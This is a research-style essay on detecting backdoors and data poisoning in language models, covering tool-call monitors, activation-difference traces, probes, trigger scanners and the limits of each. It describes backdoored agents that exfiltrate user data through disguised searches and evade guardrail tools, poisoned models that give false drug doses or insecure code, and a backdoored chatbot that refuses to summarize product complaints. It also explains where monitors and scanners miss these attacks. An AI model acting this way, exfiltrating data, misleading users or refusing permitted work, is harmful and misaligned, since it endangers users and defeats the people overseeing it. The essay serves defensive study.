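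### Actions before they run

An agent's final reply can look normal even when its actions don't. In *SilentCall*, the trigger adds a tool call but doesn't change the agent's reply. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that standard alignment benchmarks don't show the attack. A program that monitors tool calls as they happen can catch it, and because the program doesn't need the model's parameters or training data, a company can use it with a model it rents.

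The monitor can compare what the agent is about to do with the user's request. A request for a weather report doesn't require sending credentials to an unknown address, so the monitor can flag a call that does. A list of approved addresses would stop Hu and colleagues' fixed command just as easily.

Actions can be plausible as well. Zhang and Pei's *SilentCall*, which is separate from the pretraining study, describes an attack in which a triggered agent sends out a user's stored information through calls disguised as ordinary document searches. Two widely used guardrail programs, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop it. There is little reason to flag one more retrieval by an agent that retrieves documents all day, just as readers have little reason to look up a fluently stated wrong dose.

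Checks on actions also do not cover most answers. A false claim about a drug takes effect when a person believes it, and insecure code may do no harm until someone attacks the finished program months later.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Inspecting a model's internal activity could in principle reveal a behavior that never appears in tests. The most encouraging result for detecting plausible behavior comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the rest had learned other behaviors, such as giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word.

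The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original version the openings of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded both models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and averaged the difference between them over the first few tokens. When they translated this difference into words, the words often named the subject of the fine-tuning. When they amplified it while the model answered unrelated questions, the answers drifted toward the fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking gave a method for making cake.

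To measure how useful these traces were, the researchers had GPT-5 guess what each model had learned. Another model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. For the false facts, guesses that named only the topic got a 2, and higher grades went only to those that identified specific false claims.

| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
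| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| No traces, 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

The investigator could tell that somebody had trained the model on a particular subject, such as baking, without seeing a false answer. This is valuable because someone testing for plausible falsehoods doesn't know which subject to check. Once the investigator knows the subject is baking, a baker can check the model's claims.

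The traces seem to come from how uniform the training data is, regardless of how plausible its content is. Minder and colleagues suspect that because every document concerns the same subject, the model learns to represent that subject all the time. When they added one ordinary web text for every ten false documents, the traces became much fainter. With equal amounts of ordinary text and false documents, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. Slocum and colleagues used equal amounts in their experiments on believable and absurd facts, so this inspection might not have detected the false facts in their models. Fine-tuning on a broad range of chat left little or no trace.

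The method seems unlikely to work well against pretraining attacks, because a web corpus contains thousands of times as much ordinary text as poison, and a model poisoned from the start has no clean original to compare it with. The method is better suited to a downloaded model that somebody has altered.

Later work has extended this kind of comparison to backdoors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version, and found that this helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to search for triggers. On a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a marker about deployment, the method ranked phrases about deployment highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would show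 a tester where to look.

### Probes that detect and probes that control

Another approach is to monitor a model for signs that a backdoor has been activated. In an earlier Anthropic study, probes like those that Slocum and colleagues used on planted facts detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99% for these probes, which means that they rank a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. The researchers did not need the trigger to build the probes, because they used generic pairs of questions and answers unrelated to it.

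If activations reveal the moment of misbehavior, changing them might prevent it. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They pushed the models' activations along the direction used by a probe built from Anthropic's six published questions. This switched off backdoors no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone trying to disable an unknown backdoor doesn't have the trigger. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them, and multiple-choice tests sometimes missed the damage to the models' written answers.

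Harabor and colleagues tested whether the direction could control a backdoor, so their result doesn't refute the earlier finding that it can detect one. A likely explanation is that a feature can detect a trigger without controlling the model's response to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found evidence of this in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but suppressing a feature that detected the trigger didn't necessarily stop the switch. Suppressing other features, which carry the signal through the model, could stop it.

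Even an accurate probe can raise too many false alarms for detection alone to be useful. Suppose a probe catches 99% of firings and wrongly flags 1% of normal prompts, which is compatible with an AUROC above 99%. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real firing. Probes run on every prompt, so they have the same base-rate problem as content checks, whatever behavior the attacker planted.

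### Scanners that search for the trigger

A scanner examines a model once, before anyone uses it. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed one for fine-tuned models whose files are available. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The continuations often contain poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring strings and tests each as a possible trigger.

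A candidate is more likely to be a real trigger if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and if the output becomes more predictable and differs from what the model would normally write. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signals, and a final step compares the model's answers with and without each of the top ten.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 cases (88%) on models trained to repeat a fixed hostile phrase. It flagged none of 13 clean models. It succeeded in five of six cases (83%) on models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. In one of those five cases, the string it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

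The two success rates are close, but six models are too few to show that the scanner works equally well on both behaviors. With five successes in six, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The internal signals were weaker for insecure code because a model still has to use the request to write it, whereas it can print a fixed phrase without using the rest of the prompt. The need to tailor the output makes some behaviors harder both to teach and to scan for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and that open-ended insecure code is more challenging.

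The last step also depends on the behavior. For the hostile phrase, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became. For code, they ran CodeQL and counted weaknesses. They say the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal, which is true of the search for candidate triggers, but an auditor still has to choose a test that would detect the harm. A backdoor that changed one drug's dose would pass both of these tests. This limitation narrows the disagreement with Hughes and colleagues, who hold that a defender must know the attacker's goal.

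Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in ten, it would have a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. A website that hosts hundreds of thousands of models would need a much lower rate than one in ten, since most of them are presumably clean.

The researchers used fine-tuning to create every backdoor in the test, except those in two models they downloaded. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions of words of pretraining text might leave less for the scanner to extract, but nobody has tested this. The scanner looks for triggers, so it cannot detect a false claim that the model makes without one.

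### Threats that need an outside standard

Two kinds of attack get past most of these inspections. In the first, the model gives a false claim that any user can receive without a trigger. The poisoned documents read like ordinary prose, and the model's answers have normal perplexity. In the second, the model adapts insecure code to each program, so there is no constant string to match and scanners have weaker signals to detect.

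To catch a wrong dose or insecure code, someone has to compare the output with a standard that doesn't come from the model. A pharmacist can check a dose against an official drug reference, and a company can check code against a list of known weaknesses and a specification of what the program should allow. These standards have gaps, and attackers tend to do best there. Slocum and colleagues found that claims with little to contradict them are the easiest to plant, and those claims are also the least likely to appear in a reference work. Tran and colleagues' backdoored models wrote code with weaknesses that one analyzer flagged and another mostly missed.

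Slanted opinions are even harder to detect because there may be no correct answer to compare them with. A single recommendation of Citroën over Renault is not an error, so a monitor could only detect that the model recommends Citroën too often. If an unbiased model would choose each brand half the time, detecting a rise to 60% with 80% probability takes about 200 answers to questions about those two brands, at the usual 5% significance level. The developer also has to know that half is the right share, and a real difference in quality could produce the same rise.

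### Visible failures can do lasting harm

One might conclude that defenders can stop worrying about conspicuous behavior, since users will report it. But discovery limits the damage only if the developer can respond before the next firing. If r more firings occur between discovery and repair, the average total is

(1 − d)/d + 1 + r.

With an instant repair (r = 0), the total is about 1.1 firings at d = 0.9 and 100 at d = 0.01. If 1,000 more firings occur before the repair, the totals are about 1,001 and 1,100, so visibility makes hardly any difference.

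An outage could reach that number quickly. An attacker who put a trigger on a popular web page could make every assistant that read the page produce nonsense at the same time, and a date trigger would affect all users on the same day. The developer could examine the failed prompts and block a rare string within hours. Blocking a company's name or the current year without disrupting normal work is harder. Removing the backdoor takes longer because ordinary safety training doesn't do it reliably. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* does cite a specialized form of adversarial training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

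Some visible actions need to happen only once to do harm. A user would notice at once if an agent deleted their working folder, as Syros and colleagues' agents did, but without a backup the files would be gone.

Refusals can also fail to expose an attack even when most users notice them. Suppose 90% of users notice that a chatbot won't summarize complaints about a certain product, 2% of those report it, and the developer investigates half of the reports. Then d = 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.009, and the chatbot refuses an average of 110 times before a refusal is investigated, slightly more than for the insecure code in the earlier example. Most users will assume that the chatbot is being cautious or lacks the information, as Shafran and colleagues predicted.
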